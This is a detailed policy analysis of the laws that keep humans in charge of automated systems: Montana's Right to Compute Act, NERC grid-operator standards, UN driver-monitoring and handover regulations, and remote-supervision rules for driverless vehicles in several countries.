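Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) still requires deployers to develop a "reasonable" risk management policy after deploying the system. They must consider guidance from the US standards institute NIST, an ISO standard or another recognised framework. (The Act cites "ISO/IEC 4200", apparently a slip for ISO/IEC 42001.) A plan prepared under federal requirements is enough. The Act sets no deadline for writing the policy, does not require anyone to test it or train staff, and contains no penalty.

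The Act may not even cover the load-shedding tool. The duty applies when a "critical" AI system controls a facility in whole or in part, and a tool that only advises an operator arguably controls nothing. A critical system must make, or be a substantial factor in, a "consequential decision", which the Act does not define. The Act also excludes technology that gives information or recommendations in natural language, as long as an acceptable use policy forbids unlawful content. EPRI's alarm assistant answers operators in plain English, so it could well be excluded. The owner of a system that disconnected customers by itself would have a much weaker argument for exemption, but could still write the policy the Act requires after switching the system on.

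Legislators removed the shutdown requirement from Montana's bill, as MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* correctly reports, but some supporters still describe the law as if it had one. Mackinac Center's *Right to Compute Moves Forward in Other States* says the law includes a shutdown mechanism and an annual risk management review, but neither is in the enacted text. The mistake about shutdowns is understandable because LegiScan's title for the bill still mentions them.

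The amendment may also make it harder to bring the requirement back. Most of the Act limits government by requiring that restrictions on the lawful use of computing be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The original bill listed the ability to return infrastructure to human control as one such interest, but the enacted version lists the development of a risk management policy instead. The list is not exhaustive, so a state agency could still defend a rule requiring an off switch, but the agency itself would have to establish the compelling interest.

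Local officials are already unsure how far the Act limits them. Vanderby (2026) reported in *How MT's Right to Compute Act stymies data center regulation* that when residents asked Yellowstone County to block a proposed data centre, the commission's chair said, "We don't know what we have the power to do".

In *Right to Compute Explained*, Barkley and Chinault argue for strong limits on AI regulation but accept that lawmakers can require human override mechanisms for critical infrastructure.

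No other state appears to have enacted Montana's infrastructure duty, although MultiState reports a narrower computing law in Arizona. Local Solutions Support Center's *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* lists proposals in New Hampshire, Ohio, South Carolina and Virginia, most based on a model from ALEC, a conservative group that drafts state legislation. New Hampshire's 2026 bill did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). South Carolina's bill went to a House committee in January 2026, the last step shown in the South Carolina General Assembly's *Right to Compute Act* (2025).

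Ohio's bill has advanced further. A House committee reported an amended version on 10 June 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*, but the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 392* records no vote by the full House. The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* is stricter than Montana's law in one way, as it would require the risk management policy to conform to a recognised framework, not just consider it. The operator could adopt the policy before deployment or within a reasonable period afterwards. The bill exempts AI that only does preparatory work or carries out decisions a person has already made, and does not require an off switch.

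## Electricity rules that put trained operators in charge

Electricity law in North America and Europe requires trained people in grid control rooms, whether or not those rooms use AI. The rules regulate who may run the grid and what grid companies must achieve, and the main ones do not mention AI. They already bind grid companies, while the EU AI Act's oversight duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply.

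### Who may sit at the desk

In the United States, NERC's standards become binding when the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them under section 215 of the Federal Power Act. In Order No. 817, FERC (2015) approved revised standards on transmission operations (the TOP family) and on coordination across wider regions (the IRO family). A third family, PER, covers personnel.

Some titles in these standards sound like jobs but refer to organisations. A Transmission Operator is a company that runs high-voltage lines, and a Balancing Authority is an organisation that matches supply to demand in its area. A Reliability Coordinator oversees a wider region. NERC's glossary defines a System Operator, however, as an individual who operates the grid or directs its operation in real time, so an AI system cannot be one.

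NERC's *Operating Personnel Credentials* standard, PER-003-2, requires all three kinds of organisation to staff their real-time operating positions with people who hold a valid NERC certificate. It also lists the competences each role needs. Staff at a Transmission Operator, for example, must be competent in areas including emergency operations, protection and control, and voltage. Someone without a certificate may perform a reliability-related task only under the direct supervision of a certified operator stationed at that position, who keeps "ultimate responsibility" for the task.

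Auditors can check all this fairly easily, because a company must be able to produce a list of its operating positions, the certificates of the people assigned to them, and work schedules or logs showing who was on duty. It must keep evidence covering the last three years or the time since its last audit, whichever is longer. The standard classes any failure to fill a position with a certified person as "severe".

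But PER-003-2 does not specify how many positions a control room needs, and the company draws up its own list of positions. After buying an AI tool, the company could probably merge two desks into one and still comply if a certified operator sat at the remaining desk.

NERC's *Operations Personnel Training*, standard PER-005-2, requires the same organisations to use a systematic approach to training their System Operators. Each organisation must list the reliability-related tasks its operators perform, train them for those tasks and verify that they can do them. When it adds or changes a task, it has six months to verify that they can perform it. The standard doesn't expressly require an organisation to list "judge the AI's switching advice" as a task, but one that did would have to train its operators to do it.

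### The duty to act

Under TOP-001-6, each Transmission Operator and Balancing Authority must act to keep its area reliable, either directly or by issuing Operating Instructions, which are binding commands to other companies. NERC's *Proposed Reliability Standards and Definitions*, filed with FERC in 2015, similarly requires Reliability Coordinators to act or direct others to act.

Under NERC's *Transmission Operations* (TOP-001-6), generator operators and local distribution companies must comply with an Operating Instruction unless the action is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. If they can't comply, they must tell whoever issued the instruction.

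The standard also requires a Transmission Operator to monitor its lines and to ensure that a person or system assesses the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes. When the company finds that the grid has exceeded an operating limit, it must start its plan for correcting this. Exceeding some limits could spread failures across a whole interconnected grid, and the company may not stay over those limits for longer than a set time. The standard makes no exception to these duties for faulty software.

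Most of these duties fall on companies, but TOP-001-6 gives the operators themselves the authority to approve planned outages and maintenance of monitoring and control equipment. If a supplier wants to take an AI monitoring tool offline for an update during a storm, the operator on shift can refuse, provided the tool counts as part of the company's "monitoring and assessment capabilities". The company must also notify its Reliability Coordinator when such equipment fails unexpectedly for 30 minutes or more. Neither provision helps much when a tool stays online but produces wrong results.

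### If AI gives the order

In the earlier example, an AI system recommends disconnecting 150 MW of customers during a storm. How far the standards restrict it depends on who or what carries out the disconnection.

The standards fit well with AI systems that only advise operators. FERC (2015), in a rule on control-room communications, quotes NERC's definition of an Operating Instruction as a "command by operating personnel" to change or preserve the state of grid equipment. A discussion of "potential options or alternatives" is not an Operating Instruction. The AI's advice therefore has no legal force until an operator turns it into a command. The operator can reject advice about an overloaded line, for example, but the company must still deal with the overload another way.

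If the transmission company lets the AI system send the order straight to the local distribution company, no operating personnel have issued the command, so the distribution company arguably has no duty to obey it. That is an odd result in an emergency, when everyone needs to know which orders are real. The transmission company could reply that its operators authorised the system in advance, so the system's messages count as theirs. The definition does not settle the point, and neither NERC nor FERC appears to have ruled on it. A distribution company that receives a properly formatted electronic order may also not know that nobody approved it, and TOP-001-6 does not forbid it to comply.

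The standards are weakest if the AI system opens the breakers itself. A Transmission Operator may act "via its own actions", and a signal from the company's own software plausibly counts as one. The standards could hardly require human approval for every such signal, because relays and automatic generation control already act without it. PER-003-2 would still require a certified operator at the desk, but it would not require that operator to approve each switching operation or to have enough time to do so.

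Another NERC standard, PRC-012-2, covers Remedial Action Schemes, which are sets of equipment that detect predetermined conditions on the grid and automatically correct them, for instance by disconnecting a generator or a block of customers. The standard requires the Reliability Coordinator to review each scheme before it enters service, and requires the scheme's owners to test it periodically. An AI load-shedding system might qualify as such a scheme, but the wording leaves room for its owner to argue that a model which has learned from data when to act does not detect "predetermined" conditions. That would be a strange result, because the less predictable system would get lighter treatment.

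The standards clearly prevent a company from leaving a control room empty or assigning an operating position to software, since only a certified individual can fill such a position.

NERC's standards cover only the bulk power system, broadly the equipment that runs at 100 kilovolts or more, and leave most local distribution to the states. Some utilities already use automatic switching on local networks to isolate a fault and restore power to nearby streets. If a utility added AI to that switching, PER-003-2 would generally not require a NERC-certified operator to supervise it.

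### Europe and China

The EU's counterpart is the System Operation Guideline, Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485, which is binding law despite its name. Articles 58 to 63 cover staff training at transmission system operators, the companies that run national high-voltage grids. An employee in charge of real-time operation must complete training and pass a formal assessment, and may not work unsupervised in the control room without a certificate. The certificate lasts at most five years, though the company can extend it.

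The main difference from North America is that each European company sets its own level of competence and certifies its own staff, whereas NERC runs a common programme. This makes it easier for a company to add a new AI tool to the assessment or to leave it out. The Guideline requires training on the systems that operators use and on recognising and responding to exceptional situations. It also requires practice in a simulated control room. A company could use those sessions to test whether operators notice wrong advice from an AI tool, but the Guideline doesn't specifically require this.

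The Guideline leaves much the same gap on automatic switching as the NERC standards do. It prohibits uncertified employees from working alone, but that rule does not apply to software. The AI Act's oversight duties could fill part of the gap from December 2027, but only for systems the Act classifies as high-risk.

China's basic regulation on grid dispatch (the central direction of power stations and grid equipment), issued by the State Council in 1993, requires dispatchers to train, pass an assessment and obtain a certificate before they start work. It also prohibits anyone from operating equipment under a dispatch centre's control without the permission of the dispatcher on duty, except in emergencies that threaten people or equipment. Read strictly, this restricts independent action by AI more than anything in TOP-001-6 does. However, a dispatcher could presumably give an automatic system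 standing permission, and the regulation does not specify what that permission would have to cover.

Recent Chinese policy mostly promotes the use of AI in energy. In September 2025 the country's economic planning commission and energy administration issued joint opinions that set a target of deploying at least five specialised large models in areas such as grids and power generation by 2027. China does not appear to have a binding national rule specifically on AI in grid dispatch.

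### No AI standard in North America

In November 2024, NERC published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations. The paper defined the terms, described the risks of using such tools in a control room and advised companies to keep people in the loop. It is not binding, and two years later NERC does not appear to be drafting a standard on the use of AI in grid operations.

NERC and FERC are also dealing with AI as a user of electricity. Data centres draw very large amounts of power, and some can disconnect suddenly when the grid is disturbed. *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (Patel, 2026) reports that in July 2026 FERC ordered NERC to file mandatory standards for data centres and other "computational loads". A September presentation by PJM (2026), which runs the largest US regional grid, reproduces the project's draft definitions, which cover sites used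 mainly for purposes such as AI training, cryptocurrency mining and delivering software. NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026).

Under this project, a company that trains AI models in a large data centre may soon have to meet reliability standards for the electricity it uses, but a company that uses one of those models to help run the grid would have no new duty.

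The US Department of Energy has mainly acted as a funder. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the department's Genesis Mission funds AI tools that manage grid operations, speed up studies for connecting new plants and support operators in real time. ERCOT runs most of the Texas grid, and its white paper *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) presents machine learning as decision support that gives operators insights and recommendations at critical moments. Existing standards handle this kind of decision support best.

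The industry has noticed the compliance problem. PJM held a summit in October 2026 on applying AI to its own work, where board member Le Xie called for "responsible optimism". Khan (2026), in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, reports that speakers also discussed how AI fits with regulatory compliance. New York has also audited utilities' use of AI and saw a risk in "growing dependency", according to a report in *AI in the Power Sector*, a collection of articles from the trade publication Utility Dive.

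### Guidance without penalties

Two official documents address AI directly. Great Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, published guidance on the ethical use of AI in the energy sector in May 2025. It covers how companies should govern AI, assess its risks and make sure staff have the right skills, so that AI is safe, secure, fair and environmentally sustainable. The guidance adds no new obligations. Ofgem considered existing law and licence conditions adequate, and it can enforce those conditions whatever tools an energy company uses. But a company that ignored the guidance might find it harder to persuade Ofgem afterwards that it had managed the risk properly.

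The other, more technical document is a set of principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and its Australian counterpart published it in December 2025 with partners in several other countries. Wills, in *CISA’s AI Guidance to Power Plants*, lists the four principles: understanding AI, considering whether and how to use it, setting up governance and testing, and building in oversight and safe ways to fail. The agencies want a person to remain responsible for decisions that affect safety, and they advise against letting large language models make such decisions in operational technology.

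That advice applies more directly to the load-shedding example than anything in the NERC standards. A power company that let a language model decide which district to disconnect would go against it. But the principles are voluntary, and neither CISA nor its partners can fine a company for departing from them. The principles could still become binding if a regulator wrote them into a licence or a buyer wrote them into a contract.

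### Does an accountable operator make an AI rule unnecessary?

The case for leaving the law unchanged is stronger than it may appear. The reliability standards regulate results and responsibilities, so they don't go out of date whenever the software changes. A company that exceeds a critical limit for too long is in breach whether the cause was an AI model, a faulty sensor or a tired operator, so it has good reason to test its tools. Operators have also used imperfect software for decades. A special AI standard would have to define AI, and a broad definition would cover harmless forecasting tools, as a broad high-risk class would in the EU.

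For tools that only advise, much of this seems right. The law already says who decides and who answers for the decision.

Holding operators accountable does not help them judge whether an AI tool's advice is good. An auditor can confirm under PER-003-2 that the person at the desk held a valid certificate, even if the AI tool on the screen is wrong a third of the time in storms. TOP-001-6 requires companies to test the backup for their control-centre data links at least every 90 days and to start repairs within two hours if a test fails, but it requires no similar test for software that interprets the data.

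The 2003 blackout cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. During it, operators at the Ohio utility FirstEnergy remained accountable but did not realise for more than an hour that their alarm software had failed. A later NERC standard, TOP-010-1(i), requires a separate monitor that tells operators when their alarm processor has failed. It also requires companies to have a process for checking the quality of the analysis behind their real-time assessments and showing that quality to operators.

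This is the strongest evidence that the existing rules address software at least in part. A company that uses AI in its real-time assessments should have to judge the quality of the AI's output. However, the company chooses its own criteria, and an AI tool that only ranks alarms or suggests switching may not be part of the assessment. An alarm monitor is also better at detecting a program that has stopped than one that produces wrong results with high confidence.

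Updates make the problem harder. NERC's cybersecurity standard CIP-010 requires companies to record a baseline configuration for important systems, including their software versions, and to control changes to it. *AI Change Management for Utilities*, a September 2026 article by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, points out that a supplier can update a model and change how an AI tool behaves without touching that baseline, so the utility's change process may miss the update. An operator who had learned over six months when to trust the tool would then be relying on experience with a different model. Ampyx Cyber sells compliance advice and has an interest in finding gaps, but such a missed update is plausible, particularly for tools that run on a supplier's computers.

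The case for a new rule is strongest for AI that switches equipment by itself, because the certified operator may have no decision left to make. Independent review of such a system beforehand could also depend on whether it fits the definition of a Remedial Action Scheme, which was written for simpler automation. NERC could close that gap in review by amending the definition, without writing a general standard on AI.

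## Rules for the person in the driver's seat

Grid operators train for their job and hold a certificate, but most people who supervise automation in a car have only an ordinary driving licence, and many have probably never read the manual. Vehicle regulators therefore place many of the requirements on the car, which must check whether the driver is paying attention, warn them if not, and stop if the warnings fail.

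A driver using driver assistance must supervise it constantly, a fallback user only has to respond to a takeover request, and a passenger has no driving duty.

The UN regulations on these systems bind carmakers, while each country's traffic law sets what the person in the driver's seat may do. Germany, for instance, lets the driver of a Level 3 car turn away from the road but requires them to stay alert enough to take over.

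### How a car checks that the driver is watching

UN Regulation 171 covers Level 2 systems. Sixty-one parties to a 1958 UN agreement apply it, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. The original text, reproduced in the Official Journal of the European Union's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), defines driver disengagement as the system's determination that the driver cannot currently perceive, plan or decide safely and intervene. A daydreaming driver who faces the road is therefore unlikely to count as disengaged. The introduction acknowledges that monitoring cannot directly assess "cognitive disengagement".

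The car must monitor the driver's hands and gaze. The carmaker specifies which areas are relevant to driving, but cannot include the dashboard. A glance back at the road must last at least 200 milliseconds to count. The carmaker also needs a strategy for drivers who repeatedly look away briefly, such as requiring a longer look back.

The regulation limits how long each stage of the warnings can take. Added together, the limits give these latest times at speeds above 10 km/h:

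| Stage | Eyes off the road | Hands off the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | 5 seconds | 5 seconds, or 10 if the car can confirm that the driver is watching |
| Stronger warning, with sound or vibration | 8 seconds | 15 or 20 seconds |
| Instruction to take unassisted control at once | 13 seconds | No separate limit |
| Car starts to bring itself to a stop | 18 seconds | 25 or 30 seconds |

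At 130 km/h, a car travels about 180 metres in the five seconds before it must warn a driver who is reading a phone, and about 650 metres before it must begin to stop itself. A cautious carmaker would warn sooner or skip stages, which the rules allow.

If the driver still does not respond, the car must come to a safe stop. A car that can propose or start its own lane changes must also be able to move towards a slower or emergency lane on a motorway, when this is possible and safe. A driver who triggers this response more than once loses the system until the car next starts, which is a mild penalty because the driver can restore the system by switching the car off and on again.

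The driver can override the system at any time, and turning the wheel against it must take no more than 50 newtons of force, roughly the weight of five kilograms. The regulation also prohibits carmakers from misleading customers about the level of automation. An authority could reasonably ask whether a label such as "Level 2++" complies.

### Taking hands off the wheel

The original regulation required hands-on warnings even for a driver who was watching the road. Amendments that became binding on 26 September 2025 relaxed this rule (United Nations, 2025). They let carmakers omit hands-on requests in some conditions and offer system-initiated manoeuvres, such as lane changes the car starts without waiting for the driver to confirm (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R171*, 2024). BMW then became the first manufacturer in Germany to get a hands-off system approved under the regulation (Robotics and Automation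 News, 2025). The system, in the iX3, uses eye-tracking when it changes lanes.

A second set of amendments goes further. The UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted it in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). It will probably take effect in early 2027, after the usual six-month period for objections. Cars will be able to start manoeuvres themselves on motorways with the driver's hands off the wheel, and on all other roads, including city streets, with the driver's hands on it, according to *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* (2026) by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group.

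Negotiators have also defined a category beyond the motorway, the "highway-like road", which has at least two lanes, a speed limit of 80 km/h or more, a physical barrier between directions, and no junctions or crossings on the same level. Pedestrians and cyclists are prohibited on a highway as Regulation 171 defines it, but a cyclist could lawfully be riding on a highway-like road. GlobalAutoRegs records that a proposal to allow hands-off driving on such roads at up to 130 km/h under the 2025 amendments too went forward for a vote in November 2026.

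At a January 2026 meeting of the UN working party on automated vehicles, China's delegate asked for evidence that anyone had checked the earlier versions were safe before extending them, and Norway's raised a similar question, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026). The chair of the drafting group replied that each set of amendments added new uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies. That explains why the amendments came so quickly, but it doesn't answer the question. The working party adopted the draft even though Norway also warned that combining hands-off driving with manoeuvres the car starts itself might bring driver assistance too close to an ADS.

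There is a reasonable case for the change, because a hand on the wheel is weak evidence of attention and a camera that follows the driver's eyes is probably better. Norway itself welcomed the improvements to driver monitoring. But ETSC objects that a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else, and according to the regulation's own introduction, drivers supervise less as a system improves. Under the amendments, the car does more while the driver stays fully responsible, including for an overtaking manoeuvre that the driver did not choose.

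### China and the United States

China does not belong to the 1958 agreement and has been writing its own mandatory standard for what it calls combined driver assistance. Its industry ministry published a draft in September 2025 and planned for the rules to apply from 2027. Like Regulation 171, the draft required cars to monitor the driver's hands and gaze. It covered systems ranging from simple lane-keeping to those that follow a navigation route. The standard now appears to be adopted but not yet in force.

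Chinese and UN rules may not match closely even where they have the same aim. China's expert told the UN working party in May 2026 that the "highway-like road" did not fit the country's road classification. China is also treating parking separately. According to GlobalAutoRegs, two Chinese standards bodies expected approval of a mandatory standard for assisted parking by the end of 2026 and one for fully automated parking in early 2027.

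The United States has no equivalent federal standard. A company can sell a Level 2 system there without first showing a regulator how the car detects an inattentive driver or how soon it warns them. In 2021 Congress ordered research into driver monitoring, including its use to prevent misuse of driver assistance, but no binding standard has followed. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, is updating its guidance on automated driving, but that guidance is voluntary and concerns ADS.

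NHTSA can still act after a system is on the road, by treating weak driver monitoring as a defect and seeking a recall. ETSC prefers this part of the American system because US manufacturers report crashes to one national authority, while it describes Europe as "driving blind". That slightly overstates the problem, since Regulation 171 requires carmakers to report serious crashes to the authority that approved the vehicle. But ETSC is right that the EU has no central agency to investigate them.

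### The takeover request under Regulation 157

At Level 3, the car needs to detect whether the person in the driver's seat could start driving again soon, but no longer whether they are watching the road. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive the car on motorways. It has been in force since January 2021 and at first applied only below 60 km/h, as Prime Mover's *UN adopts first binding regulation for level 3 autonomous trucks* explains. Later amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h.

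The system has to keep checking that the fallback user is available. It needs at least two separate signs from the previous 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls. Without them, it must warn the user immediately, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must issue a takeover request. It must also issue one if the user leaves the seat or unfastens the belt.

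For an event the system can foresee, such as the end of the motorway, the request to take over must come early enough for the car to stop safely beforehand if nobody responds. For an unexpected event, it must come as soon as the system detects the problem. The car keeps driving in the meantime. It must make the warning stronger within four seconds, and it must switch off anything unrelated to driving on its built-in screens, such as a film.

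If the person still has not taken over, the car starts slowing to a stop, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request, though it can start at once after a severe failure. At 130 km/h, the car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds. In that time, someone who has spent half an hour on email must look up, work out what the traffic is doing and take the wheel. The regulation sets a minimum for how long the car waits, which is easy to test, but it does not require the car to check whether a particular person can regain a proper grasp of the road in that time.

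### The 2026 rules and the argument over handover

The new UN rules on automated driving cover a much wider range of systems. They consist of UN Regulation 185, which UN countries adopted in June 2026 but which is not yet in force, and a parallel text, Global Technical Regulation 26. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) calls them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The rules distinguish features that can hand control to a fallback user from those that do not rely on one.

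For the first kind, the ADS has to assess whether the user is available and carry out a "deactivation procedure", during which control passes to the user. At the end, the user must be "suitably engaged". The criteria for this include touching the steering wheel and looking at "the driving task relevant area". If the handover cannot go ahead, the ADS may have to reach a mitigated risk condition instead. The rules seem to tie the length of the handover to the time available in each situation, whereas Regulation 157 gives a figure in seconds. This flexibility suits systems as different as a motorway pilot and a city shuttle, but makes it more important to define when a handover starts and when it has succeeded.

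Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC think the definitions are too loose. Before an October 2026 meeting in Sydney they submitted eight changes, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises:

| Issue | Proposed change |
|---|---|
| Advance notice | Telling the fallback user to prepare would not count as starting the handover. |
| Requests from the user | The ADS would have to respond to a request to switch it off. A feature that does not rely on a fallback user could start the handover only if it assessed the person as available to drive. |
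| Warnings | A visual signal, plus sound or vibration, would continue throughout the handover. It would grow stronger if the user was slow to re-engage, and would include vibration when the user had to respond immediately. |
| Other activities | Films, games and similar activities that the car allows only during automated driving would stop when the handover started. Music and navigation could continue. |
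| Transfer of control | The ADS would reduce its control gradually as the user took over, and could increase it again if the car was responding unsafely. |
| "Suitably engaged" | The user would have to be physically positioned to operate the controls, look at the relevant areas and have shown an appropriate response to the transfer. |
| Time runs out | If the user was still not suitably engaged, the ADS would end the handover and reach a mitigated risk condition. If the user had started the handover, the ADS could simply carry on driving. Either way, it would promptly tell the user why. |
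| Too little time | A feature that relies on a fallback user would have to reach a mitigated risk condition if there was not enough time for a safe handover, or if it could not complete one. |

Several of these fix unclear drafting. For example, the current text does not clearly define when a system-initiated handover begins, and someone could read it as requiring the ADS to start one whenever the user asks, even if the user is half asleep.

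The redefinition of "suitably engaged" matters most. A person can have a hand on the wheel and glance at the road without noticing the lorry that caused the takeover request. The current reference to a single relevant area is also odd, because a careful driver checks the mirrors before taking over. Under Regulation 157, looking at the mirrors already counts as a sign of attention. The new requirement to show an appropriate response is harder to meet by accident than the steering-wheel test it replaces.

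A test of how someone responds to the transfer is also harder to build than a test of where they are looking, because the car must first give that person some control. The proposal for gradual transfer would make this possible, since the ADS could reduce its control, check whether the person steers sensibly and take over again if not. The risk is that for a few seconds the person and the ADS would both be steering, with neither clearly in charge.

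A stricter test would also make more handovers fail, so more cars would stop when their users could have driven on. A car stopped in a motorway lane is dangerous too. The proposal is still better than the present wording, because a user who is not ready cannot make the car safe, while engineers can improve where and how it stops.

None of these changes is binding yet. The UN group responsible for them decides by consensus, so a single delegation can delay a proposal. The group starts its next phase of work in The Hague on 7 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver drafts.

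### Britain's user-in-charge

Motoring organisations worry that carmakers and courts will blame the fallback user for whatever goes wrong. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from the international motoring federation FIA, argues that responsibility should not pass to the user while an automated system is driving. The UN rules cannot settle who is responsible because they regulate vehicles, but Great Britain has settled much of the question by statute.

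The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a legal role called the user-in-charge, a person in the vehicle who is in a position to control it but is not doing so while an authorised self-driving feature is engaged. The user-in-charge commits no offence because of how the vehicle drives. If the car speeds or runs a red light, the regulator pursues the authorised self-driving entity, the company responsible for the system.

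The immunity covers only the driving. The user-in-charge must still be licensed, insured and sober, and remains responsible for other duties, such as making sure children wear seat belts. Other vehicles will have features that need no user-in-charge. Everyone aboard is then a passenger, and a licensed operator is responsible for oversight.

Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but the immunity depends on an authorisation scheme that the government planned to complete in the second half of 2027.

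The immunity ends when the user takes control or when the time the car allows for the takeover runs out, whichever comes first. Someone who sleeps through the request could therefore be held legally responsible as a driver again while the car is still bringing itself to a stop. A gradual handover would make it harder to identify when the user took control. The ADS might ease off the steering as the user takes over, and be able to take it back a second later. After a collision in those few seconds, a court would have to decide which of them had control.

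## Rules for people who supervise vehicles remotely

A robotaxi has no fallback user. When its automated driving system (ADS) cannot handle a situation, the person who helps may be in another city or country. Germany, Japan and California have binding rules on remote supervision. Great Britain has a statute but not yet the licensing rules needed to put it into effect. The new UN regulation on automated driving mentions remote support repeatedly but leaves most of it undefined.

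### Four kinds of remote support

According to GlobalAutoRegs, in October 2026 the UK sent the UN working group on automated driving a paper that sorts remote support into four kinds. To compare them, suppose a driverless car has stopped behind a broken-down lorry. The only way past is across a solid line, and the car requests permission from a remote worker to cross it.

| Kind | What it means | What the worker might do |
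|---|---|---|
| Remote termination | Disabling an ADS feature until someone lifts the ban | Switch off automated driving in this car |
| Remote fleet management | Observing vehicles without performing the driving task | Notice on a map that the car has stopped, and send a recovery crew |
| Remote assistance | Giving information to an ADS that keeps driving | Tell the car that it may cross the line |
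| Remote driving | Performing the driving task from a distance | Steer the car round the lorry |

The Law Commission's *Remote Driving* (2023), which advised the British government, describes remote driving as a person outside a vehicle using wireless connectivity to control it on a public road. Remote assistance leaves the automated driving system (ADS) in control. AVSC (2023), an industry consortium on automated vehicle safety, defines remote assistance as guidance, suggestions or recommendations without direct control.

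A worker who only answers "yes" is giving remote assistance, because the ADS still has to find a gap in the oncoming traffic and steer through it. If the ADS cannot detect whether the oncoming lane is clear, and the worker checks the camera images and answers "clear, go now", the worker has done some of the detecting and planning involved in driving.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines a remote driver as someone who performs "part or all" of the driving task in real time, and it counts recognising objects and planning manoeuvres as parts of that task. Read literally, this definition would make the worker a remote driver. But the same rules let a remote assistant give the vehicle "information or advice", so the company would argue that the worker is only an assistant. That argument would be good if the ADS could still keep the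 vehicle stopped despite the worker's input, but poor if it simply carried out whatever the worker entered.

Stopping a car raises the same difficulty. California treats real-time braking as remote driving, yet a remote assistant must be able to bring the vehicle to a controlled stop. The difference is presumably that the assistant sends the ADS a request to stop, while a remote driver operates the brakes directly.

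UN negotiators have not resolved this either. A proposal for UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a companion text to the UN rules, covers cases where an ADS needs support for "tactical functions" while still performing the entire driving task. Under EU and Californian law, tactical functions such as planning a manoeuvre are part of the driving task, so an ADS that needs a person's help to plan is arguably not performing all of it.

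The label matters to companies because it determines which rules apply. In California, a remote driver needs a state permit and an assistant does not. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), the department aligned both definitions with SAE International's J3016 after the industry complained that the earlier wording did not match industry standards.

### Germany's technical supervisor

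A 2021 amendment to Germany's Road Traffic Act allows driverless vehicles to run in approved areas under a "technical supervisor". If a vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must first enter a mitigated risk condition. It must then propose manoeuvres that would let it continue and send the supervisor the data needed to judge them.

The supervisor must assess the proposed manoeuvre and approve it if the data allow a proper judgement and it would not endanger road safety. A supervisor whose camera picture has frozen should therefore leave the car where it is. If the ADS cannot handle some other problem, the supervisor may specify a manoeuvre for it to carry out. The car must check that instruction too, and refuse it if it would endanger anyone. The German arrangement is therefore fairly clearly remote assistance.

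The supervisor can deactivate the ADS at any time, and must do so without delay when the vehicle signals that this is necessary. Passengers can also deactivate it. In both cases, the vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition by itself, and the supervisor must promptly contact the people inside.

German law requires an ADS to be able to drive in its approved area without permanent monitoring, so the supervisor is on call, need not watch constantly, and can look after several vehicles. The Act sets no maximum number of vehicles per supervisor.

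A 2022 ordinance requires supervisors to have a degree or a state-certified technician's qualification in an engineering field, training from the manufacturer and a driving licence for the class of vehicle. An engineering qualification may help a supervisor interpret a fault message from the brakes. It is less obvious that it helps them judge whether a car can safely pass a lorry, which they probably have to do more often.

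Germany has separate rules for remote driving. An ordinance in force since December 2025 permits it for a five-year trial period and treats the person at the remote controls as the driver.

### Japan, the EU and Great Britain

Japan regulates the driverless service rather than the job of supervising it. Since April 2023, a company has needed a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission to run vehicles with no driver. The commission asks local mayors for their views before issuing one. The company must appoint a supervisor, either on board or at a remote station that receives pictures and sound from around the vehicle. A remote supervisor must monitor the equipment that provides these pictures and sound, and end the automated service immediately if it is not working.

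One remote supervisor can cover several vehicles. In the town of Eiheiji, where Japan's first permitted service began in 2023, one person watched three small carts on a fixed route. Three carts per person is a modest ratio, and these carts were slow and their route was short.

At EU level, the rules concern the vehicle's design. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), since amended, sets type-approval requirements for fully automated vehicles. As adopted, it recognises a "remote intervention operator", who may confirm a manoeuvre that the ADS proposes while the vehicle is at a standstill. The solid-line question fits that description. The operator can also switch the ADS on or off, ask it to stop safely and change the route. After a safe stop, the operator can ask it to move to a nearby place at no more than 6 km/h.

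The operator must not drive, and the ADS must continue to perform the whole driving task. The regulation allows a person to drive the vehicle by remote control for maintenance or after a safe stop, but only at up to 6 km/h, from within ten metres and with the vehicle in direct view. Remote driving under these limits could not support a taxi service.

An EU manufacturer need not include a remote operator. If it does, it must provide cameras covering the inside and surroundings of the vehicle, an audiovisual link for passengers, and a way for the operator to open powered doors remotely. The vehicle must record each request to the operator and each reply. After a collision, it cannot resume normal operation until its own checks, the operator or both have confirmed that it is safe.

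The European Commission left the rules for operating these vehicles to Member States, so staff qualifications and numbers depend on national laws such as Germany's. A car with the same type approval could therefore be supervised by an engineer in one country and by someone with different training in another.

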